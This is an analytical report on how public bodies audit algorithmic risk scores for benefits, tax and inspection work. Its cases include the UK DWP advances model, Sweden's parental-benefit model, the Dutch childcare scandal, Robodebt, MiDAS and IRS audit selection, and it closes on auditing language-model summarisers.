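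Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that an internal DWP assessment from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment under freedom of information law. The finding is serious, but it doesn't show how large the disparities were. In a system that handles more than a million requests a year, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

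The department first published detailed results in July 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The results showed that the model over-referred non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over. Big Issue reported that these groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims.

Couling had an explanation for both. Pensioners normally can't get Universal Credit, but they can if their partner is under pension age, and the model tends to flag such couples. People from abroad usually can't claim either, unless they are resident in Britain, and the model flags some of these residents too. When Sarah Olney, an MP on the committee, pointed out that the over-referred age groups started at 45, Couling replied that pensioners can have much younger partners. That is true, but these couples probably don't explain the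 whole pattern. DWP could test this by checking whether the model also over-refers single claimants aged 45 to 54.

### Fairness or effectiveness?

Couling also told the committee that he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness" assessment. He argued that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for example by claiming to be disabled because disabled people get more money, so a good model will flag more people who say they are disabled. In his view, a model should be judged on whether it is better at finding fraudsters than at catching legitimate claimants.

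This argument is partly right, because a higher referral rate for one group doesn't prove that a model is unfair. Fraud may be more common among the requests recorded for that group. In DWP's 2025 assessment, refusal rates were equivalent for UK and non-UK nationals, which also suggests that the flags were about equally accurate for both.

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still subject more honest people in one of them to examination. Suppose 10,000 people in each group ask for an advance. The model flags 200 people in the first group and 400 in the second, and officers refuse 30% of the flagged requests in each. The model passes Couling's test, but 280 people in the second group are examined before they get their money, compared with 140 in the first. DWP would need to know how common fraud is in each group to judge whether the extra flags are justified, and it has not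 measured fraud in a random sample of advances.

The refusal rates also depend on the officers' decisions, so an officer who was too suspicious of foreign claimants would make the model's flags on those claimants look more accurate than they were.

Couling went further and said the department could not do an equality-duty investigation of these models, particularly for fraud, though he added that it does do equality analyses. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people with protected characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached that duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. An agency that uses a fraud model would be unwise to assume it can do less than the court required.

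### What the advances model has saved

The National Audit Office estimates that the model has saved £4.4 million since May 2022, and Schofield told the committee that the savings were below £5 million. Staff rejected around 7,000 of the requests that the model identified over three years, so the saving is roughly £630 per rejection. The average advance in 2024–25 was about £570. The saving therefore looks like little more than the value of the advances that officers refused, and it probably includes any advances they wrongly refused to honest claimants.

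The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked what assurance the department had that the model was value for money without an estimate of its cost. Schofield did not give a cost but replied that the model was a small, experimental part of DWP's controls. Couling said it was not clear whether machine learning could be used to tackle fraud at all, because fraudsters don't tend to follow open patterns.

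MPs have secured more openness from DWP, which has promised to publish its assessments in future and has shown committee members unpublished material in private. But none of the published findings gives the share of officers' decisions that were right, and the random control cases can't be used to calculate it.

A second officer could check whether the rejections were correct by re-examining 400 of the 7,000 rejected requests. At two hours each, this would take only about 800 hours, or half a year for one person, and the margin of error would be at most five percentage points. Re-examining a similar sample of flagged requests that officers approved would show how much fraud they had let through.

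### The trial in Targeted Case Reviews

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave none of the rates. The answer may be accurate, because the advances model refers requests to a caseworker who decides on a payment, and DWP presumably does not call that a fraud investigation. But someone who read only this answer would not learn that a model was choosing claimants for examination.

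By 19 November the DWP had disclosed that it was testing a model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. IBTimes UK reports that DWP staff will always make the decisions on these claims. Some of the model's criteria will stay confidential. Dame Sarah Healey, who now holds Schofield's old post, said that the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

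The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, objected that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so many people with correct claims go through an intrusive check. The Lab has studied these reviews for two years and published a report on them in September 2026, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

The 21% describes reviews in general and doesn't measure the model on trial. It is also close to an average that can be calculated from official figures. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* reports 1.15 million reviews in total by March 2025. Subtracting the other two years leaves about 202,000 for 2023–24.

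| Year | Reviews | Share that found something wrong | Claims found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% | 7,700 |
| 2023–24 | about 202,000 | 24% | 48,500 |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% | 184,700 |
| Total | 1.15 million | 21% | 240,900 |

Couling told MPs in December 2025 that the rate had since risen from 21% to about 28%, because staff had become more experienced and were now doing the full review. If he is right, nearly three-quarters of the people reviewed still have nothing wrong with their claims.

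The changing hit rate makes the trial harder to judge. If DWP compares the model's hit rate in late 2026 with the 20% rate in 2024–25, it will attribute to the model improvement that came from the reviewers' experience. A fair test would compare the model's selections with claims selected by the existing method in the same months. The same reviewers should check both sets without knowing which method chose each claim.

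DWP is also better placed to audit this model than the one for advances. Couling said that the random sample behind the department's annual fraud and error statistics is normally about 20,000 cases. DWP could run the new model on the Universal Credit claims in that sample and count how many of those with known errors score above the threshold. This would give an estimate of the detection rate without any extra reviews, as long as the developers had not trained the model on the same claims.

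### How thorough are the reviews?

The programme's origins provide some incidental evidence about the quality of human checking. DWP suspended some controls during the pandemic and reviewed the claims later. Couling was puzzled that his staff found so little fraud, and the analysts told him that their own sampling was much more detailed. He then proposed that reviewers use the samplers' method, and this proposal became the Targeted Case Review.

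The department discovered that officers doing a lighter check were missing errors, but only because another team had examined claims more thoroughly. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* shows that the random sample still found more incorrect claims than the targeted reviews in 2024–25. DWP says this is because the reviews focus on larger errors. The reviews had saved 11% more money than forecast by then, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out that reviewers also missed errors.

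The way DWP divides the work could also affect quality. Contractors do a little under half of the reviews, but they have to hand some cases back because only DWP staff can make certain decisions. The DWP decision-maker may then depend on the contractor's reading of the bank statements, so an auditor should test whether decision-makers ever disagree with the contractor's conclusions.

Official claims about the programme need checking too. Schofield told the hearing he thought the reviews had initially returned seven pounds for every pound spent, but later corrected this, saying DWP had initially expected that return.

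The hit rate also does not measure how the reviews affect people. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes the case of a 64-year-old woman from Bristol, whom it calls Jane. DWP knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Her first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025, and DWP told her to repay nearly £2,000. The Independent Case Examiner, who handles complaints that DWP has failed to resolve, found that the department had given her wrong advice about service charges and ordered it to pay her £250.

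DWP is supposed to wait at least six months between reviews. It started Jane's second review less than three months after the first, apologised, and then restarted it in March 2026. It opened a third in November, again too soon. The examiner upheld another complaint because DWP had not followed up Jane's requests to speak to its welfare team, and recommended an apology and £100. DWP then told her she would face no more reviews.

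Nothing suggests that the model being trialled selected Jane. Her case matters here because the first review found an overpayment and so would probably count as a success in the statistics, which would not show the distress or the department's bad advice. A model that ranks claims by the chance of error could also keep selecting the same people if their circumstances stay complicated. A rule against reviewing a claim again within six months would help, but DWP already had that rule and broke it in Jane's case.

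### Sweden switches off its model

In 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, began using a machine-learning system to give risk scores to people who claimed temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who stay at home with a sick child. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. Investigators had to find out whether the parent was entitled to the money. The agency said that anyone who was entitled would receive it whether or not the system had flagged the application.

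In November 2024, the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of the system. According to Computer Weekly, they found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees at disproportionate rates. They also found that it was largely ineffective at identifying men and rich people who had committed fraud. These findings are related because investigating some groups more often leaves fewer investigations for everyone else.

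The journalists worked without the model, using 2017 results that Sweden's social insurance inspectorate had collected on about 6,100 people the agency had investigated. The agency had chosen roughly 1,000 of them at random, which made the analysis possible because the random cases showed how common errors were in each group. The data was seven years old at publication and depended on the judgments of the agency's investigators about who had done something wrong.

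The inspectorate had used the same material and concluded in 2018 that the selection method did not meet the standard of equal treatment. Försäkringskassan disputed the analysis and kept using the method for another seven years.

The data-protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Försäkringskassan stopped using the system during the inquiry, and IMY closed the case in November, saying that any risks had ceased. IMY could still have ruled on whether the system had been lawful, which would have helped people flagged in the previous 12 years and other agencies with similar models. Closing inquiries on this ground gives agencies a good reason to switch off their models before inspectors reach a conclusion.

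Försäkringskassan gave a different reason for stopping, saying it wanted to assess whether the system complied with the EU's AI Act. It also said it had no plans to bring the system back because it now receives data on absences from employers. This may be the best outcome of the case. Unlike a risk score, an employer's record that a parent was at work on Tuesday is direct evidence about a claim for that day, and an officer can check it with the parent.

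### The Dutch childcare scandal and SyRI

People often run together the two best-known Dutch cases, but they concerned different systems and ended in different ways.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the system did not show them why an application had scored high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

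Officials could stop the payments and demand proof. Many parents then had to repay years of benefit because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the fee, since the office and the courts read the law as all or nothing. The model did not select all of these parents. The office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used.

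The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one such group in 2017, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws continued to investigate. In July 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that the risk model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

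Better review of the scores would have spared some of these parents, especially if the officials had known why the model flagged them. But an official who read a file carefully and found the missing signature would still have demanded all the money back, and a second official applying the same rule would have agreed. An audit of the officials' accuracy could therefore have rated this office as excellent. To find the real fault, auditors would have had to ask whether the penalty was reasonable, which is a question about the law and has little to do with the score.

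SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked data from many government bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, mostly in particular neighbourhoods. It produced risk reports, and officials decided whether to investigate. Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

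The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not check the state's claims about them. They found the system insufficiently transparent and verifiable. They also held that a risk report itself had a significant effect on a person's private life, even though an official would look at it before anyone acted.

Much of the problem with SyRI was that nobody outside the government could have known whether it flagged the wrong people, and the court did not find that it had. The state did not appeal the judgment.

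### Nine algorithms at the Dutch Court of Audit

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's public auditor, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*. Unlike the court in the SyRI case, its auditors could go into the organisations and inspect how they ran their systems. They checked each algorithm against basic requirements for governance, the data and model, privacy, security and ethics.

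Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements, and six did not. The police, for instance, did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. Two other bodies had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without proper agreements about who was responsible for what. Only some of the nine dealt with benefits, including one the tax authority used for rent benefit.

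The audit was good at finding missing controls before they led to a scandal. Its ratings are much less useful for judging how the algorithms affected people. The auditors did not re-decide a sample of cases, so an algorithm could meet every requirement even if officials were accepting its mistakes.

The Court of Audit followed up in October 2024 with a survey of 70 government organisations. They reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. Only about 5% of the systems were in the public algorithm register. The real number of systems is probably higher because the organisations supplied the answers themselves. The court counted the systems but did not repeat its detailed tests on all of them.

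### Michigan and Australia without the officers

Michigan and Australia removed human review from a large share of cases, so their experience can help test how much harm review would have prevented.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' wage records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two did not match. The questionnaire often went to an online account the claimant no longer used. If no satisfactory reply came within about ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without staff reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

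Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone that year. It later reviewed its findings from the period.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings re-examined | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | about 85% | about 34,200 |
| Staff had some involvement | 22,589 | about 44% | about 9,900 |

If staff had reviewed all the automated cases and had also been wrong 44% of the time, the state would have made about 17,700 false accusations in those cases. Review would therefore have prevented around 16,500 false accusations, or nearly half of the actual total.

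This estimate is rough. The cases left to the computer may have been those in which people never replied, which anyone would have found hard to judge. Staff may also have done very little in some of the cases counted as theirs. Still, the figures are about the most direct evidence from a real welfare agency, and they support both sides of the argument over human review. Staff involvement was associated with far fewer mistakes, but more than four in ten accusations were false even when staff were involved.

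Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began on a large scale in 2016, used a fixed calculation rather than a statistical risk score. A computer divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 from July to December, then lose her job and live on benefits from January to June. The calculation spreads her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

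Before Robodebt, officers looked into mismatches like this and could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme, the recipient had to explain the difference. If she didn't, perhaps because her old employer had closed, the system generally raised a debt based on her average income. The government unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people in this way.

An officer with the payslips would have cleared our example case in minutes, but one with only the yearly total would have repeated the computer's calculation and got the same wrong answer. Before the scheme, officers had themselves used averaging in some cases when they could not get better evidence. Human review would have prevented most of the harm only if the department had restored both the officers and the old duty to collect evidence.

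### One check that a British agency removed

A smaller case, which involved data matching but no risk score, shows how useful a single check can be. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also pays Child Benefit. It matched its records against Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country for more than 12 weeks. A pilot in 2024 also checked payroll records early in the process, since someone with a job in Britain has probably returned.

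HMRC dropped the payroll check when it launched the scheme more widely in August 2025. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and over 8,000 people who were entitled to the benefit had lost it without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. If all of those people were among the 23,794 claimants, about one suspension in three was wrong. HMRC had not formally assessed the risks of its decisions.

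HMRC brought the check back within weeks of the problems emerging, restored some payments automatically and let people confirm their entitlement by phone. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends payments. By April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each. It calculated that the first rollout saved £60 million.

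The auditors say that removing the check led to many more wrongful suspensions. Their press release gives no error rate for the pilot, so readers cannot calculate from it how many the check would have stopped. But the case suggests that a simple comparison with a second data source can remove many false flags before an officer has to look at them. The order of the steps also matters, because stopping a payment over a wrong match can leave a family short of money that week, which is more harmful than the nuisance of a letter.

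### Who sets off an audit?

Routine audits examined several of these systems, but lawsuits and journalists did more to end them.

| System | What set off the main inquiries | Who examined it | Was the accuracy of staff measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK advances model | Routine audit, then pressure from MPs and campaigners | National Audit Office, and DWP itself | No |
| Swedish parental benefit model | Journalists, six years after an inspectorate's report | Inspectorate, journalists, data-protection authority | No |
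| Dutch childcare benefit | Complaints, journalists and MPs | Ombudsman, data-protection authority, parliamentary committee | No |
| SyRI | Lawsuit | A court that could not see the model | No |
| Nine Dutch algorithms | Routine audit | Court of Audit | No, it rated the controls |
| MiDAS | Lawsuit and press reports | The agency, re-examining its own cases | Partly, about 44% of findings wrong |
| Robodebt | Complaints, then lawsuits | Ombudsman, Federal Court, royal commission | No, most cases had no officer |
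| UK Child Benefit matching | Problems after the launch | HMRC's internal auditors, National Audit Office | No, it counted wrongful suspensions |

The pattern may exaggerate how much routine audits miss, because the well-known cases are mostly those in which early checks failed. A scandal can lead to a royal commission, but few people hear about it when an auditor persuades an agency to fix a model.

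Even so, early checks in Sweden and Australia found or examined the problem. Sweden's inspectorate reported unequal treatment in 2018, but the agency could disagree and continue. The Commonwealth Ombudsman looked at Robodebt in 2017 after many complaints and recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients. It did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The government conceded that averaging was unlawful in a Federal Court case in November 2019, after two more years of debts, and a royal commission condemned the whole scheme in 2023.

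The outsiders also relied on the official auditors more than one would think from the headlines. The Swedish journalists would have had much weaker evidence without the inspectorate's data and the randomly selected cases in it. A court or a newspaper can force an agency to stop using a score, but it usually can't order officers to examine a thousand ordinary claims. An audit body that can arrange such a review should do it early and keep the results, even if the agency rejects its conclusions.

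None of the independent auditors in the table had someone else re-decide a sample of officers' cases. Michigan's agency did something similar, but only after people had lost wages and tax refunds to false findings. DWP has 7,000 rejected requests on file and several thousand trained reviewers, so it could do the same for its advances model before any lawsuit.

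## What have audits of tax and inspection scores found?

Official reviews of tax and inspection scores have mostly checked whether agencies kept the right records. Academic researchers have learned more about whom the scores select and what they miss. Their best evidence comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which audits thousands of randomly chosen tax returns each year in addition to those it considers suspicious.

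### Five systems at the IRS

The IRS began using AI to classify tax returns and pick out issues to examine in 2017. In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's official watchdog, reported on five systems that help choose which cases staff work on. All five were in use and counted as high-impact under memorandum M-25-21.

Two of the five systems had no documented impact assessment, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than the memorandum. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing. The fifth had records of that testing, and of oversight, validation and changes to the model.

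IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. But managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" such checks, according to the report quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The systems draw on a central data warehouse whose internal web page advises users not to rely on it instead of the source systems for operational decisions. Deciding whose tax return to examine is surely an operational decision, so a record of how staff judged the data good enough would have been useful.

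The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations. It said that in July it had introduced a standard process for checking data, and it promised to finish the impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline for all federal agencies.

A review of documents can show that nobody wrote down what a system was for, or that an agency cannot repeat its own tests. It can't show whether the scores are accurate, and neither can the Dutch Court of Audit's ratings. The four systems without test records may flag the right people more often than the one with good records.

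An earlier TIGTA audit paid more attention to accuracy. It recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine its models. According to Accounting Today, the agency had trained them on current tax returns, not past examination results. Past results reflect whom the agency used to suspect, but an agency needs the results of new examinations to learn how many of its flags are false.

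This evidence may soon be scarcer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the IRS had lost many of the people who worked on AI. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reports that officials expected fewer audits, and therefore less data for training models. One official said the agency might shelve a model that flags returns because it might lack the staff to do the audits.

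The public can see only some of the IRS's AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025, and TIGTA put the number at 225 by December. The Treasury's public inventory listed 61, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*.

### Whom the IRS audits

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, and its selection software doesn't use it. But *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The study, first released in 2023, covered 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and about 780,000 ordinary audits.

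The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One method weighted each return by the probability, so a return with a 70% probability counted as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer's return and 0.3 of a non-Black taxpayer's. This gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The other method fitted a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability, and gave a gap of 1.34 points.

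The true gap should lie between the two estimates. The weighted average understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The straight line overstates it if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more. The researchers tested both conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include race, and found that both held.

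The findings above did not require random audits, because the IRS knows whom it has audited. Elzayn and colleagues did need random audits to test whether Black taxpayers were audited more because they underreported more tax, since the selective-labels problem meant ordinary audits could not answer that question. They used 71,878 audits from the National Research Program, in which examiners check a random sample of returns almost line by line.

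The researchers concentrated on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes, because much of the racial gap in audit rates came from this group. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but the IRS audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported by similar amounts.

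The random audits also let the researchers test other ways of choosing returns. They ranked the randomly audited returns by four measures and took the top 1.45% of each ranking, the share of claimants that the IRS actually audited. Two rankings used the true amounts, which no agency can know in advance, and the other two used a model's predictions.

| Returns selected by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
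|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | n/a |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

The gap reverses when audits aim to find the largest sums missing from returns instead of wrongly claimed credits. The main IRS programme for these taxpayers looks for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to, often because a child doesn't qualify. Examiners found errors about dependents on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others'. One likely reason is that people often can't claim the child of a partner they live with but aren't married to, even if they help to support the child. The largest sums were missing from the returns of people who had hidden so much business income that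 they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

Neil Couling of DWP told MPs that the department should judge a fraud model by how well it finds fraudsters. The IRS results show that this test depends on which kind of wrongdoing the agency chooses to look for. Two models can each be good at their own task yet produce racial gaps in opposite directions.

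A human check of each selection would probably not have revealed this. About three-quarters of the audited returns claiming the credit came from a programme that selects returns automatically, without an examiner's review. An examiner who did review them would have found many real errors in claims for a child, but no sign of the larger sums elsewhere.

The audits are also a weak check on some of the scores. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of these claimants by post. About two-thirds take place before the refund, which it normally withholds until the audit is over. If the IRS gets no reply in time, it generally disallows the item in question, so a rejected claim may mean only that the claimant did not understand the letter or couldn't find a school record.

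Changing the target would be expensive. Auditing one of these returns costs the IRS about $370 if there is substantial business income and $23 if there isn't. Selecting returns by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted overclaims would raise the share of audited returns with such income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit from $33 to roughly $345. For the same number of audits, the IRS would spend about ten times as much and find 1.7 times the underreporting. With a fixed budget, it might find less than it does now. The choice of target is at least partly political, and an official who treats it as a technical setting will probably not notice making it.

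The IRS commissioner at the time, Daniel Werfel, confirmed the findings and promised changes, according to the advocacy group CSSP. In September 2023 he told the Senate that the agency would substantially reduce postal audits focused on certain refundable credits, including this one, and was changing how it selected returns. Fewer audits would spare many people but might not change the ratio between the groups. The study's data ends with tax year 2018, so it can't show whether the changes worked.

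### Inspectors who see the premises

Food inspectors check the kitchen in person, while benefits officers and tax examiners mostly work from documents that the person supplies. Each food inspection is therefore a fairly direct test of the score. The business also normally stays open during a visit, whereas a benefits claimant may wait weeks for money. But the agency still learns nothing about the premises it doesn't visit.

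In most of the UK, councils inspect food businesses and give them a hygiene rating from 0 to 5. The Food Standards Agency tested a tool that predicted the rating, so that councils could first visit the businesses most likely to do badly. Councils would have been free to ignore the tool, and an officer would still have inspected each business and decided its actual rating. The tool did not get beyond a trial.

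For two months in 2014, Chicago's restaurant inspectors worked in their usual order while analysts calculated when they would have reached each establishment by following a model's scores. Of the establishments with critical violations, the inspectors found 55% in the first half of the period. They would have found 69% in the model's order, and would have reached the violations about a week earlier on average. The comparison is fair because the inspectors visited every establishment in it, so no outcomes were missing.

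However, one of the model's strongest predictors was the group of inspectors assigned to the visit. Some inspectors record violations much more often than others, so a restaurant could move up the list because a strict inspector was due to visit. A food agency that trains a model on past ratings will have this problem even if it leaves out the inspector's identity, because the ratings already reflect how strict each inspector was.

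Inspectors who know that a restaurant has a high score may also look harder for violations there, which would make the score seem more accurate than it is. A second inspection is a less reliable remedy than a blind re-review of a benefit file, because the owner can clean the kitchen between visits. It would be easier not to tell the first inspector the score.

Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better inspections. Hyunjin Kim and colleagues studied a pilot in which an American inspections department gave its inspectors rankings from two algorithms. Both algorithms predicted violations considerably better than the existing method, but the inspectors' decisions did not improve. They often overrode the rankings, partly to meet the department's other goals. They would probably have found more violations if they had followed the rankings more often.

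### How much could better targeting gain?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace-safety rules, can inspect only a small fraction of workplaces. One of its past programmes chose some workplaces for inspection at random from a list of dangerous ones. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2023) used this random selection to compare workplaces that OSHA had inspected with similar ones that it had not. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

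The researchers then used machine learning to estimate what other selection rules would have achieved. OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The two rules could have given very different results, because a dangerous workplace isn't necessarily one that an inspector can make safer, and the researchers needed the random inspections to check whether they did.

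The published estimate for environmental inspections is larger but less certain. Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks (2018) predicted which facilities would fail an inspection under US water-pollution law. They calculated that sending inspectors to the riskiest facilities could uncover more than seven times as many violations as existing practice. This fell to about twice as many when they gave every facility some chance of inspection and accounted for each state's budget.

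Both figures depend on predictions about facilities that inspectors had not visited, and the inspectors had not chosen their past visits at random. The lower figure is more useful to a regulator. If an agency inspects only facilities with high scores, the others will soon learn that they can pollute with little risk. The occasional visits to low-scoring facilities would deter them from polluting and, if the agency chose those facilities at random, would also provide a control sample.

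### The April 2026 deadline

The Administrative Conference, the federal body that commissioned Karanicolas's study of AI in enforcement, adopted recommendations on the subject in December 2024. It accepted that algorithmic tools can make enforcement more efficient, accurate and consistent. It also wanted agencies to consider whether a tool would create or worsen bias, whether officials could understand and explain its output, and how much of the decision it would hand to software. It recommended that agencies that go ahead assess the risks, check data quality and set up oversight.

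These recommendations are advisory, but Memorandum M-25-21 made similar practices compulsory for high-impact systems from April 2026 and required agencies to stop using any that did not comply. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Department or agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and withdrew four others from use |
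| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no finished independent review |
| State | Met some requirements for two uses, but gave no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
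| Health, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation | Gave no reply and posted no updated inventory |

The agencies supplied these answers and inventories themselves. An agency can also comply by relabeling a system as not high-impact, because the requirements then no longer apply. Sometimes the new label is reasonable. The two uses that the Energy Department reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, and a general office assistant is unlikely to be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

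Agencies may also disagree about whether choosing someone for examination is a high-impact decision. The IRS systems that TIGTA reviewed were listed as high-impact because they help select cases. The Labor Department, which includes OSHA, lists only one high-impact use of AI, a tool that removes personal information from documents. Either OSHA doesn't use AI to choose workplaces for inspection, or the department doesn't think the choice has a significant enough effect to count as high-impact.

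The Department of Health and Human Services listed nearly 450 AI uses and classified two as high-impact, neither of them yet in operation, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The high-impact share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. The health department's low share is puzzling because the memorandum presumes that uses with a significant effect on health and safety are high-impact. It doesn't prove that the department misclassified anything, since many of its systems may do routine office work. The department did not answer questions about its choices.

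One of the department's systems handles reports about the safety of children whom the government's refugee office has released from its care. The office receives hundreds of these reports a day and had a backlog because it was short of staff. In 2024 the department listed an AI tool that would recommend which reports to deal with first, and classified it as a system that affects people's rights or safety.

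The next inventory contains a very similar tool under a different name. The department presumed it to be high-impact but then decided it wasn't, because it only extracts information and checks that the forms are complete. The new entry doesn't mention prioritizing the reports. The decision is defensible if the tool no longer does this. But if staff still use its output to decide which child's report to read first, the tool is working as a risk score, and its mistakes would harm the children whose reports wait longest.

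## Is this practice a template for auditing other AI systems?

A public body can audit a language model that summarises case files much as it audits a risk score, by closely re-examining a random sample. It can't have officers validate every summary, because that would take the time the summaries are meant to save. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, auditors can use the practice to check the developer's controls and the model's work on particular tasks, but not to produce a single error rate for the whole model.

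The practice has seven parts: a named person who answers for the decision, a complete record, power to stop the system, random sampling, comparison with outcomes, an independent auditor and published findings. Some transfer to other AI systems much more easily than others.

### Flags and summaries

Some public bodies sort cases with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can generate its own. This changes auditing very little. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a tool that reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day and flags people who may need urgent help. Auditors could work out how many flags are wrong, then search a random sample of unflagged letters for people the tool missed.

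Other tools write summaries. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer staff who may pose a risk, and caseworkers decide which referrals to take further. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) examines the service's transparency record for a tool that summarises the evidence in referrals from its online portal. About 16 caseworkers receive roughly 1,200 referrals a month. If each caseworker spends 1,500 hours a year on cases, they have about 100 minutes per referral.

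The Home Office has a similar tool for asylum claims. It summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview for the caseworker who decides the claim. These transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* that the tool is only an aid and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim.

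An officer can check a risk score against a payslip, but the only way to check a summary is to go back to the documents it came from. Suppose a claimant mentions on page 41 that the police arrested her brother, and the summary leaves this out. The caseworker can discover the omission only by reading page 41, and has no reason to pick that page over the others.

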